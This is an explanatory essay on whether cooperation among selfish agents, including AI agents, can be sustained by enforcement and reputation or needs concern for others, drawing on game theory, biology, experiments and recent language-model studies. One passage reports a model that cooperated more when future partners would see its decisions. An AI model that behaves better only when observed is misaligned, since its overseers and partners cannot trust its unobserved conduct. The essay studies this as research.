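# Can cooperation among intelligent agents rest on enforcement and reputation alone, or does it need concern for others' welfare?

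## The question and the concepts it needs

Cooperation is conduct that leaves a group of agents better off than if each pursued only its own immediate gain. People, firms, states and animals all depend on it, and AI agents, which are software systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, increasingly do too. But a single member can often do better still by cheating while the others cooperate. Economists, philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about what limits such cheating. Some credit penalties, repeated dealings and reputation. Others think cooperation lasts only among agents that care about their partners' welfare, and a smaller group credits commitments and rules.

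In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe a situation that may soon be common, in which two firms each assign an AI agent to a joint software project. Each agent can put in high effort, put in low effort, or contribute nothing and still benefit from the finished product. If neither firm can observe or enforce the other side's effort, each agent gains by holding back, but when both do, both firms get less than they could have.

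### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two agents choose simultaneously, and once only, whether to cooperate or to defect, where defecting means taking a private gain at the partner's expense. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among AI systems, use these payoffs:

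| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 2. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues tested modern language models (the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents) in one-shot games of this kind, and all of them defected every time.

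A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate. The term also covers some milder cases, where defecting pays only if the others make certain choices. In the stag hunt, for instance, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and a hunter does better by going after a hare alone only if the other deserts.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It need not be good for any of them. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

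Enforcement and reputation can each give an agent that cares only about itself a reason to cooperate. Enforcement is any arrangement that penalizes defection, such as a partner's retaliation, a fine or a binding contract. Suppose an outside authority fines every defector 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases, provided that the authority notices the defection and can collect. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that changes how later partners treat it. A defector gains 1 today but may lose more than that when strangers who know its record refuse to cooperate.

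### Concern for others

The other way out is to change what the agents want. Concern for others means valuing another's welfare for its own sake, and not for what it brings in return. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models it in the simplest possible way: an agent's aim is its own payoff plus a fixed weight times its partner's payoff. Call the number w, the concern weight. At w = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, and at w = 1 it counts its partner's payoff as much as its own. A's side of the table then becomes:

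| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 + 2w | 3w |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 + w |

A does better by cooperating if 2 + 2w is more than 3 when its partner cooperates, or if 3w is more than 1 + w when its partner defects. Both conditions hold when w is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, A is indifferent, because the 2 that its partner gains, weighted at one half, equals the 1 that A gives up. So an agent can give its own payoff almost twice the weight of its partner's and still cooperate.

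With other payoffs the two thresholds can differ. Let T be the payoff of a lone defector, R of mutual cooperation, P of mutual defection and S of a lone cooperator. Cooperation becomes the better reply to a cooperator once w reaches (T − R)/(R − S), and the better reply to a defector once w reaches (P − S)/(T − P). If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 1.5 and the others stay the same, the threshold against a cooperator stays at 1/2, but the threshold against a defector rises to 1. An agent with w = 3/4 will then cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Two such agents have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Hashidate proves a related result for agents that do not know each other's weights. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, cooperative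 and uncooperative equilibria can both exist under the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how much agents in general care. Two agents that care about each other may therefore still end up in mutual defection.

Huang and colleagues use a slightly different scale. Each of their agents adds λ times everyone's total payoff, including its own, to its own payoff. This is equivalent to a concern weight of w = λ/(1 + λ), so the threshold of 1/2 corresponds to λ = 1, and w gets close to 1 only when λ is very large.

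How much concern an agent needs for others depends on how much helping them reduces its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) places language-model agents in a setting where sharing information leaves the sender's payoff unchanged. An agent with no concern for others (w = 0) then has no reason either to help or to refuse, while any positive weight makes helping the better choice.

### Why behaviour alone often leaves the motive open

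The weight w summarises an agent's choices, which can have different motives. An agent can choose as if w were 1/2 because it cares about its partner or because it expects a favour back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* separates the two by whether the desire to help is instrumental or ultimate. If a person wants to go to Main Street only because she wants an espresso and believes the best espresso bar is there, her desire to go is instrumental. An ultimate desire is for something wanted for its own sake, and concern for others in the strict sense requires an ultimate desire for another's well-being. Thomas Hobbes thought nobody had such a desire, writing in 1651 that "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself". Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith disagreed. Biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an organism's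 own reproductive fitness and raises another's, which does not require a mind.

Sacrifice is a poor test of concern for others, because a person can act entirely for someone else's sake and lose nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who calls the box office so that someone else can have it. People can also act from both concern and self-interest. A driver who slows down near playing children may care about the children and also want to avoid a charge of reckless driving.

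Agents may also make sacrifices for others without caring about their welfare. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, imagine an experiment in which AI models give up credits so that other models receive more. The models might care about the others, expect to be repaid, or share the recipients' goals and see the credits as well spent. The same ambiguity arose in real incidents in 2026, including one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents running on OpenAI models appeared to give up some of their own chance of completing a task to help the group. Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence does not establish why.

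To separate the motives, an experimenter has to create conditions in which they would lead to different behavior. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his associates did this with students in the 1980s, in experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Students read notes from a lonely newcomer, "Janet", and then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read the notes objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would find out if they declined, and others that both Janet and the experimenter would know. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more help in both conditions. If they had helped only to avoid looking bad, secrecy should have removed the effect of empathy.

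That counts against one selfish explanation but not others. The students may simply have wanted to get rid of an unpleasant feeling. Batson tested this too, by letting students take the place of "Elaine", a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Those who felt empathy for her tended to volunteer even when they were free to leave, although a defender of egoism can reply that they expected the memory of her to trouble them after they left. In a further version, the experimenters described the shocks as "clearly painful but not harmful", and even students who reported a lot of empathy then behaved much as an egoist would. We would expect this of people whose concern weight is above zero but too small to outweigh the pain of the shocks.

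Perrault and Wilder made a similar comparison with AI models in a simulated world, where the models earned credits to pay for their own upkeep. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave more weight to other models' credits when it learned that future partners would see its decisions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was highly cooperative with nearly all partners, and making its decisions public changed its behaviour little. A test with only public decisions could easily have missed this difference. Perrault and Wilder warn that changing how a task is framed can dramatically alter current models' behaviour, so the finding may not generalise far.

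The motive matters because it predicts what an agent will do when circumstances change. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern should go on helping even if the copy's reward later conflicts with its own. If it helps only because the copy shares its goals, it should stop when the goals diverge.

### Four versions of the question

"Can cooperation arise without concern for others?" is an ambiguous question, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different versions.

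On its weakest reading, the question is only whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, and for selfish agents one very often does. Tewolde and colleagues consider four additions to a one-shot game: repeating it with the same partner, showing new partners an agent's record, letting players delegate their choice to a trusted mediator, and allowing contracts that move payoffs between players. Drawing on older results, they show that each addition can sustain, in equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, though repetition and reputation do so only if a further round is likely enough. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is such an outcome, so all four additions can support it.

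The theorem does not establish that agents will reach that equilibrium. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is an equilibrium too. The theorem covers all four additions, but their effects differed greatly when Tewolde and colleagues had language models play the games. Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models, and the cooperation that repetition had produced fell sharply once partners varied.

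Another question is whether cooperation yields all the available gains. In the software project, a contract may stop either agent from contributing nothing, but both may still settle on low effort. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to incomplete contracts, which cannot distinguish all the circumstances in which different actions would be best. They prove that selfish agents then lose some welfare under every available contract. The proof assumes that in some of the circumstances a contract treats alike, the best outcome is not an equilibrium for selfish agents. They accept that the proof does not apply where a contract can cover every circumstance, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome.

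In its most demanding version, the question is whether cooperation survives hidden actions, newcomers and shifts of power. A fine of 1.5 deters nobody who expects to escape it, and a bad record does little harm to a party so strong that the others must deal with it anyway. Concern can also be exploited, because with the original payoffs an agent whose w is above 1/2 cooperates even with a known defector, so a selfish newcomer can take 3 and leave the agent 0 at every meeting. Huang and colleagues therefore want methods by which an agent could prove to its partners that it is cooperative.

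People who think enforcement and reputation are enough argue that selfish agents will cooperate whenever they would lose more than they gain by defecting, so the practical task is to arrange the penalties, repeated dealings and records. Their best theorems are about whether a cooperative equilibrium exists.

Those who think concern is necessary argue that no set of penalties can cover every circumstance, so agents must give some weight to others' welfare for its own sake. Their case is mostly about gains that contracts fail to secure and conduct that nobody can observe.

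Advocates of commitments, rules and mutual transparency argue that an agent may need neither fear nor affection to cooperate. It may return a borrowed book on time simply because it promised to, or cooperate because it can tell that its partner will choose as it does. These advocates mainly ask whether cooperation can exist, and whether agents can reach it, when they meet only once and have no later consequences to fear. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) offers them some early support. Signals of similarity could get language models to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where they otherwise defected almost every time, though this became much harder with more than two players.

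## The case that enforcement is enough

### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes gave one of the best-known arguments that even a selfish person has reason to keep agreements. His opponent, the "Foole", accepts that people make covenants and that breaking one counts as injustice, but sees no reason to keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it. The Foole's best case is a breach that gains a man so much, as when he seizes a kingdom, that he no longer has to fear other people's blame or power.

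Hobbes replies without appealing to good will. He considers only cases where the other party has already performed or some power can compel performance, because he thinks mutual promises are not covenants otherwise. He then argues that a choice should be judged by what the person could foresee when making it, so a man who does what will probably ruin him has acted unreasonably even if an accident saves him. Breaking covenants probably will ruin him, because nobody can survive without confederates in a world without government, and a man who "declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him" can expect them to leave him to his own strength. An alliance might take him in by mistake, but he cannot count on that for his safety.

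This argument should persuade a purely selfish agent, provided that others learn of the breach, that the agent needs them, and that they then shut it out. Hobbes's answer to the usurper is weaker. He says that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that a man who takes a throne this way teaches others to take it from him. This answer depends on the odds, which someone who is already strong may judge differently.

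Hobbes relied on both exclusion and a coercive power that threatens "some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". Game theorists have since turned both ideas, the loss of future cooperation and outside penalties, into calculable conditions.

### Retaliation between two selfish agents

Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, with a probability δ of another round after each one. (δ, the discount factor, can also stand for how much an agent values the next round's payoff relative to this one's.) Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which they cooperate until one of them defects and then defect forever.

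An agent that keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round. Counting later rounds at their chance of happening, that is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 3 today. Its partner will then defect in every later round, so the best it can do from then on is 1 per round, worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

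Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so the gain and loss balance at δ = 1/2, where an agent can expect exactly one later round. With other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P are the payoffs of a lone defector, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If the lone defector got 3.5 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 0.6.

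The argument fails if both agents know which round is the last. Nothing follows that round, so both defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Another difficulty is that a threat deters only those who believe it. Once a partner has defected, the threat has already failed, and the injured agent has to decide whether carrying it out is still worthwhile. Under grim trigger it is, because the agent expects its partner to defect from now on, so it gets 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if no agent could gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game, including points reached only after someone deviates.

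Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, fails this test. It starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose A defects once and both agents then return to tit-for-tat. B punishes while A cooperates, then A punishes while B cooperates, and so on. From the first punishment on, B gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, worth 3/(1 − δ²). If B had let the defection pass, it would have got 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). This is better for B whenever δ is above 1/2, so a selfish and patient B would not carry out its threat, and a selfish A that can work this out has no reason to fear it.

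Under grim trigger, an agent responds to a defection by never cooperating again. But both agents would be better off if they agreed to start again, and if each expects the other to agree, the threat no longer deters defection.

### The folk theorem

The general result behind these calculations is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s before anyone had published one. James Friedman proved in 1971 that, if δ is close enough to 1, a repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium for any average payoffs that the players can jointly produce and that give each of them more than they would get in some equilibrium of the one-shot game. The players punish any deviation by playing that one-shot equilibrium forever, as in grim trigger.

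Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin went further in 1986, showing that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their security levels. A player's security level is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it defends itself as well as it can. The harshest punishments may hurt the players who inflict them, so the strategies must give those players a reason to carry them out. With three or more players, this also requires, roughly, that their interests differ enough for the group to reward or punish one member without doing the same to all. In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is 1, the payoff of mutual defection, so both theorems cover the same outcomes.

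Neither proof requires the players to care about one another. Both do assume that every player sees what the others have done, that the players are patient enough, and that there is no known last round. Wolitzky (2022) emphasises in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that how much cooperation is possible in large populations depends on who interacts with whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

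### Fines, contracts and mediators

Agents that meet only once have no future cooperation to lose, so the penalty for defecting has to come from somewhere else. If an authority detects a defection with probability p and then collects a fine F, a selfish agent that maximizes its expected payoff will cooperate when p × F is more than the 1 it gains by defecting. A fine of 1.5 is enough only if the authority catches more than two-thirds of defections, and an authority that catches one in ten has to charge more than 10. In theory, a large enough fine makes up for any detection rate above zero, but agents often cannot pay very large fines, and some are good at hiding what they do.

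A binding contract can do the same work without a fine that goes to a third party. Suppose that A and B sign an agreement under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. When both defect, the payments cancel out. A's payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 |

A and B now each do better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 has this effect. If the contract takes effect only when both have signed, signing is safe, and both expect to get 2 instead of 1. They need a court that can tell who defected and make the defector pay.

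Agents can also use a mediator. Each agent either makes its own choice or delegates it to the mediator. Both agents know the mediator's rule, which is to cooperate for both if both delegate and to defect for an agent that delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too, 1 by defecting on its own and 0 by cooperating on its own. If B makes its own choice, A gets the same by delegating as by defecting, because the mediator defects for A. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than the alternatives, and it is better when B delegates. This arrangement needs no fines, but the agents have to trust the mediator to follow its rule and give up control of the choice.

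### Organisms that enforce cooperation without caring

Enforcement occurs even among organisms that have no motives. Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root growths called nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy, so a strain that took the food without converting any should multiply faster than the others.

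Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, forced rhizobia to cheat in this way. They replaced the air around whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about 50%. Differences between strains could not explain the drop, because the bacteria came from a strain that normally cooperates. The experimenters suggested that the plants may have punished the bacteria by cutting their oxygen supply.

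According to a later review, *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020), experiments suggest that legumes form more and larger nodules with the strains they prefer, but it is less clear whether they actively penalise nodules that fix nitrogen poorly. Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026), in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, do report sanctions in peas. These sanctions act on whole nodules, not on single cells, so a poor strain might escape them by sharing a nodule with a good one.

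Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, found mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour at every level of life, from genes to animal societies. When experimenters prevented superb fairy-wrens from helping at the nest, the breeding males punished them. Honeybee queens mate with tens of males, so their workers are less closely related and should come into conflict over who reproduces. Yet honeybee colonies have very little conflict, partly because the workers stop one another from reproducing. Genomes also suppress selfish genes. The P element, a piece of DNA that copies itself within the fruit-fly genome, harms the flies that carry it, and American fruit-fly populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years.

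Kinship also explains some biological cooperation. A gene for helping can spread if the relatives who benefit carry copies of it, so relatedness acts in evolution rather like the concern weight w in a decision. Ågren and colleagues think kinship was essential to the origin of many-celled bodies and insect worker castes. But kinship cannot explain why a bacterium helps a soybean, and enforcement matters most to their argument in such partnerships between unrelated organisms.

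Ågren, Davies and Foster define enforcement broadly, as any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour within an alliance. This includes the self-destruction of cells with damaged DNA, which prevents cancers without deterring anything. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the main argument but objected to this use of the word. Ågren, Davies and Foster saw no merit in the objection in *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful* (2020). The breadth matters here because the definition includes cases where the organism can't foresee a penalty. Sanctions work on rhizobia, for example, because cheating strains leave fewer descendants. Such cases show that cooperation can last a very long time without concern for others' welfare, but they are weaker evidence about agents that can anticipate a penalty and try to evade it.

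### Whether people behave as the theory predicts

Economists have tested the theory by paying people to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ that the players know. When a match ends, everyone starts a new one, usually with a different partner. The survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; in print 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers. About two-thirds of the choices came from experiments that Dal Bó, Fréchette or both had worked on, but the survey's main results also hold for the other data.

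In their first match, 34% of subjects opened by cooperating when δ was too low for a cooperative equilibrium, and 51% did when it was high enough. By the seventh match, these rates were 14% and 49%. Experience had mostly taught people to stop cooperating where selfish agents could not sustain it. It also made people respond more to the prospect of future rounds. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases the rate of opening cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first match and by 61 points by the fifteenth.

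People who respond to incentives like this could still cooperate partly out of kindness, so Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, measured generosity separately. Their 278 subjects, mostly students in the Boston area, played repeated games in which cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. The chance of another round was 7/8. The computer also reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Retaliation could have sustained cooperation in all four versions without these errors, but the errors made always defecting the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3. The other three versions still had cooperative equilibria.

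Afterwards the experimenters gave most of the subjects $6 to divide with a stranger who had no say, an exercise economists call the dictator game. Across all the versions, 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07. Generosity mattered least in the versions where cooperation was most common. In the version without a cooperative equilibrium, where subjects cooperated on 32% of moves, those who gave had cooperated more than those who didn't, by an estimated 16 percentage points. In the other three, where subjects cooperated on 57% of moves, the difference was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

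Dreber and colleagues asked what concern weight, w, would best explain the subjects' choices. A w of 0.22 fitted behaviour fairly well in the version without a cooperative equilibrium. But when the benefit was 8, the same kind of altruism predicted too much cooperation, because it favoured strategies that hardly ever punish, and few subjects played those. In the cooperative versions, between 75% and 83% of subjects rated earning the most points in the long run above helping their partner as a reason to cooperate.

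This is good evidence that selfish foresight can explain most cooperation, though other motives may also play a part. The difference between the versions in how much generosity mattered was statistically significant only after the experimenters controlled for characteristics such as age and gender. Subjects who said they wanted to avoid upsetting their partner, or to do the morally right thing, cooperated more in the cooperative versions, so measuring generosity by a gift to a stranger may miss motives that matter between partners. In an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, Reuben and Suetens tested for selfish foresight more directly by letting players make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Players cooperated less in last rounds, and few cooperated in them even when they knew that their partner had.

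### Why a cooperative equilibrium may not be the one agents reach

Critics have long objected that the folk theorem allows too many outcomes. Besides mutual cooperation and permanent defection, it allows many unfair arrangements. Suppose that A defects in two rounds out of every five while B always cooperates, and that any departure from this pattern sets off permanent defection. A then averages 2.4 per round and B only 1.2. If both are patient enough, B will accept this, because permanent defection would give B only 1 per round. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves complained in 1993 that the theory "does not make sharp predictions".

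The experiments support the critics. In one version, the payoffs matched the running example except that a lone cooperator got the equivalent of −7 instead of 0. Cooperation could still be an equilibrium, because the chance of another round was 3/4, well above the threshold of 1/2, which does not depend on the lone cooperator's payoff. Yet by the seventh match hardly anyone cooperated in the first round. Where the temptation to defect and the risk of cooperating alone were both small, first-round cooperation reached 86%.

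The equilibrium calculation assumes that each agent is sure of the other's strategy, but people are not. Suppose A thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. With the original payoffs, grim trigger is then A's better choice only if δ is at least 2/3. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it meets this condition. In the seventh match, 56% of subjects cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 16% when it was not. As δ rises, A can cooperate with less confidence that its partner will play grim trigger. At δ = 3/4, A should cooperate if it thinks the chance of this is above one third.

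Even that does not persuade everyone to cooperate. In a small experiment with payoffs equivalent to the running example and δ = 3/4, an estimated 30% of subjects always defected, while 40% played tit-for-tat and 21% grim trigger. Tit-for-tat was popular although its punishments are not credible when both agents follow it. Using it was not necessarily foolish, since a partner who has just defected may be one who always does, and forgiving such a partner lowers one's own payoff. Luck also matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so.

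Defenders of enforcement can accept all this and reply that institutions can often make cooperation safer to try, by making further rounds more likely and by reducing what a lone cooperator loses. Outside penalties are a more complete answer, because a fine with p × F above 1, or a contract with a payment above 1, makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does. Neither agent then has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind, as they still might with moderate concern for each other's welfare.

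But penalties do not determine which agreement the agents will enforce. A court could hold B to the bargain that gives it 1.2 as firmly as to one that gives each side 2.

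## The case that reputation extends cooperation to strangers

A traveller who cheats a shopkeeper in a town he will never revisit has nothing to fear from the shopkeeper, and often little to fear from a court. But some of the people he deals with later may have heard what he did, and this reputation can lead them to refuse to cooperate with him. Biologists call this mechanism indirect reciprocity, because an agent that helps someone gets its return from a third party.

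C has lost nothing to A, however, so a defender of reputation has to explain why a selfish C would bother to refuse.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled players who meet at random and almost never meet the same partner twice. At each meeting one player can help the other, giving it a benefit b at a cost c to itself. In the running example b is 2 and c is 1. Every player has a public score, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses, and players help only those whose score is high enough.

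In one simulation, 100 players started with randomly chosen cut-offs and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. A helper gave up a tenth of what the recipient gained, and players averaged only 2.5 interactions per generation. After 166 generations, the only strategy left was to help anyone with a score of zero or more.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out when such cooperation can be stable if players know only some of the records. Let q be the chance that a player knows a given stranger's record. A player who refuses to help saves c now, but loses b later only if a potential helper knows about the refusal. Cooperation can therefore be stable only if q > c/b. In the running example, agents must know more than half of the records. The concern weight w had to exceed 1/2 for the same reason. Nowak and Sigmund point out that Hamilton's rule for kinship has the same form, with relatedness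 in place of q.

Players also need enough further encounters to make a good reputation worth earning. With the running example's payoffs, Nowak and Sigmund's formula requires more than three rounds on average if everyone knows every record, and more than five if q is 3/4. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups if the number of onlookers stays the same. When about ten players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, but only 18% in groups of 100.

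Image scoring has a serious flaw, which Nowak and Sigmund noticed themselves, in that a player who refuses to help a defector lowers its own score. Let L be what a good record is worth to player A, in units of payoff. Refusing to help saves A 1 unit, whoever the partner is. So A will help a partner with a good record only if L is more than 1, and will refuse one with a bad record only if L is less than 1, and these conditions can't both hold. If L is more than 1, A does best by helping everyone, and if everyone does this, defectors lose nothing by having a bad record.

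Cooperation also broke down in Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, for a slightly different reason. While defectors were rare, players that helped everyone did as well as players that checked scores, and sometimes spread by chance. Defectors could then return and exploit them until players that checked scores took over again.

How bad the flaw is depends on the payoffs. Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Alexander Wolitzky showed in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020) that records of an agent's own actions can sustain cooperation when an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. Suppose mutual defection gives each agent 1.5 instead of 1. A now gains 1.5 by defecting against a defector, but still only 1 by defecting against a cooperator. If a good record is worth 1.25, A will cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

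### Asking whom the agent refused

The more common repair is to judge a refusal by the reputation of the partner refused. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four rules that observers might use:

| Rule | Helped a good partner | Refused a good partner | Helped a bad partner | Refused a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
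| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |
| **Simple standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Stern judging** | good | bad | bad | good |

Under simple standing or stern judging, an agent can refuse to help a defector and keep its good reputation. Refusing saves the agent the 1 unit of payoff it would give up by helping, so its puzzling willingness to punish on a victim's behalf is in its own interest.

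In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that labels an agent good or bad based on what it did, its previous reputation and its partner's reputation. Combining these rules with the possible ways of acting on reputations gives 4,096 strategies. They found that eight, now known as the "leading eight", sustain nearly full cooperation and resist any rare alternative. These include simple standing and stern judging.

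*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out four principles that all eight norms share. Good agents cooperate with each other and stay good. An agent that defects against a good agent becomes bad. A good agent may refuse to cooperate with a bad one without losing its good reputation. A bad agent can become good again by cooperating with a good one. The norms differ on other cases, such as whether helping a bad agent is itself bad.

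If everyone shares the same opinions and errors are very rare, all eight are stable whenever b is greater than c. Errors make this harder. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues show that b/c must exceed

1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − h)],

where m is the chance that observers assign the wrong reputation, e the chance that an agent fails to cooperate when it means to, and h the chance that a defection passes for cooperation. In the running example b/c is 2. If all three error rates are 10%, the right-hand side is about 1.5 and cooperation is stable. At 20% it is about 2.6 and cooperation is not. If h is the only source of error, it must be below 1/2, which matches Nowak and Sigmund's condition that agents know more than half of the records.

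These rules require a lot of information, because to judge whether A was right to refuse B, C must know B's reputation, which may depend on whom B refused earlier. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on whether records should include this further history. They cite evidence that simpler rules, which consider only what a person did, fit human behaviour better. Glynatsi and colleagues think people mostly follow the four principles, but they acknowledge mixed evidence on whether people excuse a justified refusal.

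### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone has the same opinion of everyone else. Suppose instead that A mistakenly believes B is a defector and refuses to help B. C thinks well of B and so thinks worse of A, while D shares A's mistake and approves of the refusal. C and D now disagree about A as well as B, and they will disagree about whoever next refuses to help A.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated the leading eight norms under these conditions. Each norm competed with always helping and never helping in populations of 50. Players saw 90% of the interactions they were not part of and misread 5% of the actions they saw. The recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation. Stern judging had looked especially good in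 models where players all held the same opinion of each other player, but here its followers ended up assigning reputations at random.

The most successful norm was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging except that two bad agents should cooperate with each other. It prevailed 89% of the time. Even then, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of interactions observed.

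Murase and Hilbe later proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if people's opinions are statistically independent. Suppose A meets B while C watches. C's judgment of A may depend on what C thinks of B, but if opinions are independent, A's own opinion of B doesn't help A predict C's. A therefore gains nothing by treating good and bad partners differently, and does best either to help everyone or to help nobody. The proof covers at most two strategies at a time, so it does not rule out a stable mixture of several.

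These results make a strong case for gossip and public records, which help observers agree about who is good. More finely graded reputations also help. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced "good" and "bad" with a range of scores, so that one misread action seldom changed an agent's reputation from good to bad. With these scores, four of the leading eight strategies kept cooperation well above 75%, even when observers misread 10% of actions.

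Agents also have to learn to use reputations. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave ten simple learning programs a central record-keeper that applied stern judging, so the programs never disagreed about each other's reputations. Universal defection was still an equilibrium, and the programs mostly settled into it. When the recipient gained five times what the helper lost, they cooperated hardly more than under a useless norm. When the recipient gained ten times as much, cooperation reached only about 40%. Anastassacos and colleagues got better results by adding some agents that always followed the cooperative strategy and by rewarding the learners for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves.

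### The Maghribi traders

The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century had solved these problems in practice. They were Jewish merchants who did business around the Muslim Mediterranean, and many of their letters survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. A trader often sent goods to an agent in a distant port, who sold them and sent back the proceeds. The trader could not watch the sale, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference.

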